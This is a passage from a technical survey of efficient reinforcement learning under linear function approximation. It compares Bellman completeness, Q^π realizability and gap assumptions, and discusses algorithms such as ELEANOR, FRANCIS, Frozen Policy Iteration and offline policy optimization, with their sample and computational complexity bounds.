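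Both assumptions rule out the example behind the first lower bound of Weisz and colleagues, in which only one hidden action gave any reward at the first step. Completeness makes rewards linear, so if they are zero for enough actions to span the basis, they are zero for all actions, including the hidden one. Q^π realizability fails for a policy that never takes the hidden action, because at the first step that action would have value 0.533 and all the others almost zero, which is not linear.

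### Completeness with random transitions

With a generative model, completeness is enough for LSVI to be efficient in both samples and computing time. An online learner must also find informative data, usually by adding a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. These bonuses are not linear in the basis functions. This does no harm in a linear MDP, where the update of any function is linear, but completeness guarantees a linear update only for linear functions.

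ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, therefore adjusts the weights instead of adding bonuses. Before each episode, it picks the combination of weights that gives the starting state the highest value, among those close enough to the least-squares fit at every step. If values lie between −1 and 1, its regret over T episodes is of order dH√T, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible.

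ELEANOR also tolerates a small violation of completeness, measured by the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest error in fitting the update of any weighted sum with bounded values. If this error is I, it adds about √d × H × I to the regret per episode. The same factor √d appeared when Q* was only close to the span. But the weights at all steps depend on each other, and nobody had an efficient way to find the best combination.

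*Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRANCIS, the first algorithm for this setting that is also computationally efficient. FRANCIS collects data before receiving the rewards. For each step of the episode, it draws a random artificial reward that tends to favour directions with little data, uses LSVI to plan for that reward, and records the transition. With rewards between 0 and 1, it needs about d³H⁵/ε² episodes. It also requires that, for every direction in the space of basis functions, there is some policy whose average basis-function values have a large enough component in that direction. With a table of values, this means that no state is unreachable or extremely hard to reach.

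Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, removed this requirement. They constructed bonuses whose one-step updates *are* linear, so that value estimates can include them. Their algorithm takes

(HdA/ε)^O(A)

samples and a similar amount of time, where A is the number of actions. This is polynomial for any fixed A, but the exponent grows with A. They note that such a dependence is unusual in reinforcement learning, and they left open whether a better algorithm or a lower bound would explain it.

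### Noise only where there are no data

Deterministic transitions make large action sets manageable. The bound in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari et al., 2024) does not depend on the number of actions, and it holds even when rewards and starting states are random.

The method explores by adding random noise to the fitted weights, so that an untried action sometimes looks best. Normally the noise at each step has to exceed the estimation error, which includes the noise from the following step, so the noise grows exponentially from the last step of the episode back to the first. Capping large values would stop this growth in a linear MDP, but under completeness the update of a capped function may no longer be linear.

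If transitions are deterministic, the learner sees the exact next state for every action it has taken. It can therefore compute the next state's fitted value without sampling error, and the fit is exact for every vector of basis functions in the span of its data. Wu and colleagues add noise to the value weights only outside that span. The noise still grows exponentially there, but each episode that leaves the span adds an independent vector to the data. By the same counting argument as for OCP, this can happen at most d times at each step, or dH times in all.

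The regret is of order

d^(5/2)H^(5/2) + d²H^(3/2)√T,

up to logarithmic factors. The term with √T comes entirely from estimating the noisy rewards. If the learner knew the rewards, the regret would be only about dH².

The method also does not assume, as is common, that the weight vector is short. Suppose 100 states lead to one state worth 1, and each state has its own basis function. Representing the value at the later step takes one weight of 1, but representing the values at the earlier step takes 100 weights of 1, so the length of the weight vector grows from 1 to 10 in a single update.

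Wu and colleagues instead limit the fitted values. To check the limit, their algorithm must find the state and action with the highest fitted value among all states and actions. They assume a subroutine that does this, but there may be no efficient way to build one when the state space is very large.

### From covering directions to planning

Mhammedi and colleagues removed that subroutine in July 2026. Their algorithm only needs to find the action with the highest fitted value in a given state, which is easy when the actions can be listed. It goes through the steps of the episode in order and, for each step h, keeps an initially empty record of the directions that the basis functions can reach there.

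1. Choose a direction perpendicular to all those in the record. Invent a reward that depends only on how far the vector of basis functions at step h points in this direction, and use value iteration to find the best policy for it. Do the same for the opposite direction.
2. Play these policies many times and count how often the vector at step h falls outside the recorded span. If this is rare, try another perpendicular direction. If it is rare for all of them, the record for this step is complete.
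3. Otherwise, keep the policy that leaves the span more often, add one new direction to the record and repeat. Since there are d basis functions, this happens at most d times.
4. Find d policies whose average vectors at step h can be combined, with coefficients between −2 and 2, to give nearly the average vector of any other policy.
5. Once all the steps are done, collect rewards with the policies from item 4 and estimate the reward weights by regression.
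6. Treat the estimated rewards as exact, run value iteration on transitions collected with the policies from item 3, and return the greedy policy.

Value iteration is reliable here because the transitions and the artificial and estimated rewards are all deterministic. The labels therefore contain no noise, and ordinary least squares gives the correct update for every vector in the covered span. The policy in item 1 goes as far as possible in its direction from nearly every starting state, not just on average. So if the best policies for all the perpendicular directions rarely leave the span, no other policy leaves it much more often.

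Item 3 is harder, because starting states are random and a direction seen once might never come up again. Mhammedi and colleagues use the fact that, among n + 1 independent draws of a random vector with d entries, at most d can lie outside the span of the others, because such vectors are linearly independent. By symmetry, the chance that the last draw lies outside the span of the first n is at most d/(n + 1). With 50 basis functions and 4,999 earlier draws, this chance is at most 1 per cent. The algorithm uses this bound to pick a direction that fresh data will almost certainly cover again.

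Estimating rewards first avoids regression on noisy total rewards, which is unreliable because the weight vector of a value function can be very long, as in the example with 100 states. The weight vector for rewards has length at most √d by assumption.

The number of samples and the computing time are both polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, but the polynomial is far too large for practical use. With ten basis functions, ten steps and the parameters in the proof, the test in item 2 takes more than 10¹⁴ episodes for a single direction.

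### Policy iteration with a simulator

Linear Q^π realizability suits policy iteration, where each label is the total reward of an actual policy. It does not make value iteration work, as the two-state example shows.

With a generative model, the method of Lattimore and colleagues works in rounds. In each round, it simulates the current policy from a few informative state-action pairs, fits that policy's values, and switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to the fitted values. RL Theory's lecture notes give a bound for methods of this type.

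If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss after k rounds is at most

γᵏ/(1 − γ) + e/(1 − γ)²,

where e is the most that estimation error costs in any single greedy choice. At γ = 0.9, the first term falls to 0.05 after 50 rounds, while the second stays at 100e. The bound holds even if the policies cycle, because each of them has an accurate fit.

With local access, the planner can use only state-action pairs it has reached. Ke and colleagues explain that methods for this setting simulate repeatedly from a pair to make sure they have explored the states that follow it. If a simulation reaches a poorly explored state, the method restarts from there.

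An online learner cannot do this. Suppose it goes left, presses the button and records a total reward of 1 for going left. If it later changes its policy to wait in the left room, the recorded total is for a policy it no longer follows. With random starting states, it may never be able to repeat the measurement.

### Frozen Policy Iteration

Ke and colleagues solve this problem by fixing parts of the policy permanently. Their algorithm, Frozen Policy Iteration, stores a separate data set for each step. An action is covered if φᵀΣ⁻¹φ ≤ ε², where φ is its vector of basis functions and Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over the stored data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. For a covered action, the value estimated from the data has an error roughly proportional to ε.

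1. In a state where some action is not covered, take such an action. In a state where all actions are covered, take the action with the highest fitted value.
2. After the episode, find the last step at which the action was not covered. Store that state and action, together with the total reward from there to the end of the episode. Discard everything else.
3. In a state where all actions are covered, compute the fitted values only from the data that first made them covered. Later data cannot change the choice of action there, so the policy in that state is frozen.

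After the last uncovered action, the learner passes only through states where all actions are covered. Its choices in those states no longer change and transitions are deterministic, so if it takes the stored action in the same state again, it will follow the same path to the end of the episode. The stored reward is therefore a valid, though noisy, label for the policy that produced it and for every later policy.

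Each data set holds at most about 2d/ε² entries, up to logarithmic factors, because the algorithm adds only uncovered actions. Ke and colleagues show that once all actions in the starting state are covered, the policy is near-optimal from that state.

This last claim is surprising, since the optimal path might lead from a covered action to states the learner has not explored. Suppose we change the policy in one of those unexplored states. The stored actions keep their values, because their paths never pass through that state. By Q^π realizability, these values nearly determine the value of every covered action, so those values can hardly change either. The learner's choice in the unexplored state therefore makes little difference to the total reward on a path that started with a covered action.

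The number of episodes that fall short of the optimum by more than ε is at most of order d²H⁴/ε². A second version runs the method at several levels of accuracy and has a regret over T episodes of order

√(d²H⁶T),

again up to logarithmic factors. For one-step problems this is d√T, the best possible rate. In longer problems the factor H³ is costly. With ten basis functions, ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 10,000√T if we ignore constants and logarithms. It is below the largest possible regret of 10T only after a million episodes.

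If every Q^π is only within κ of the span, the bound grows by about √d × H² × κ per episode. The running time is polynomial when the learner can list the actions.

Ke and colleagues tested the basic version on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and balancing an inverted pendulum. Their basis divided each state variable into four intervals, and they averaged the results over five runs. The algorithm did better with freezing than without it, which supports the main idea, but they did not compare it with standard methods. To save memory, they kept only the last 20 covariance matrices for each step, which the theorem does not cover.

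The restriction to deterministic transitions roughly fits many common benchmarks. Ke and colleagues point out that in these benchmarks, which include balancing a pole on a cart and controlling simulated robots, randomness comes mainly from the starting position.

### A gap and low variance instead

*Provably Efficient Q-learning with Function Approximation via Distribution Shift Error Checking Oracle* (Simon Du, Yuping Luo, Ruosong Wang and Hanrui Zhang, 2019) keeps the assumption that only Q* is linear and also assumes a suboptimality gap. As in other methods that use a gap, the total reward is a valid label for Q* once the estimates at later steps are accurate enough.

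The difficulty is knowing when the estimates are accurate enough in the states that a new policy will reach. The oracle in the title checks whether some function in the class could fit the existing data well and still be badly wrong in those states. If so, the learner collects more data. For linear functions, this check is an eigenvalue problem.

The method requires the low-variance condition from the online setting, under which a policy's average squared loss is at most a constant times the square of its average loss. In a deterministic system with one starting state, each deterministic policy reaches a single state at each step, so the constant is 1. Randomness can make the constant much larger. If a policy loses reward only from a starting state that comes up once in 100 episodes, the constant must be at least 100.

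Ke and colleagues list the method among those that need deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. Du, Lee and colleagues' 2020 method for an inexact basis has the same requirements, and Wu and colleagues say it cannot be extended to random starting states. Completeness and Q^π realizability allow random starting states and need no gap, but they require much more of the basis.

### What is known for random transitions

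When transitions are random, the number of samples is no longer the main obstacle under either assumption. The next table summarizes the results for online learning without a gap.

| Assumption | Samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Completeness | Polynomial | Polynomial if the number of actions is constant or every direction is reachable |
| Every Q^π linear | Polynomial | Polynomial only with a classification subroutine that may be NP-hard |
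| Only Q* linear | Exponential in the worst case | Exponential in the worst case |

The deterministic algorithms do not extend easily to random transitions. In Frozen Policy Iteration, a stored action may lead only through covered states on one run but reach uncovered states on another. The policy can still change in those uncovered states, so the stored reward may become invalid. Ke and colleagues left this case open in March 2026. Under the completeness assumption, Mhammedi and colleagues explain that small gaps in coverage at one step can grow at the next. In simpler models, an algorithm can safely ignore states that are hard to reach, but here removing them can make the completeness assumption fail.

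Learning from a fixed data set has advanced further. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, November 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that allows random transitions and assumes that every Q^π is linear. The data must consist of complete episodes from one policy, and no policy may visit any set of state-action pairs more than C times as often as that set appears in the data.

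The algorithm works backwards and does one regression per step. To label an action, it follows the recorded episode and adds up the rewards until it reaches a state where the fitted values of the actions clearly differ. It stops there and adds the highest fitted value minus the margin of error, as an estimate of the remaining value.

Suppose the fitted values of two actions are 5 and 1, each with a margin of error of 1. The algorithm subtracts the margin from the higher value and uses 4 as its estimate. If the true values are 5.5 and 0.5, a policy that takes the first action with probability 0.7 is worth exactly 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 4. For any true values within these margins, some random choice between the actions is worth 4. The labels are therefore correct on average for a real policy, so Q^π realizability guarantees that the basis can fit them, and the algorithm does not need to identify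 that policy.

The number of episodes grows as 1/ε² and polynomially in d, H and C. This does not contradict the exponential lower bound of Wang, Foster and Kakade for fixed data, because their data set leaves out the special states, which complete episodes covering every policy would include. Zheng's algorithm assumes this coverage, while an online learner would have to explore to get it.
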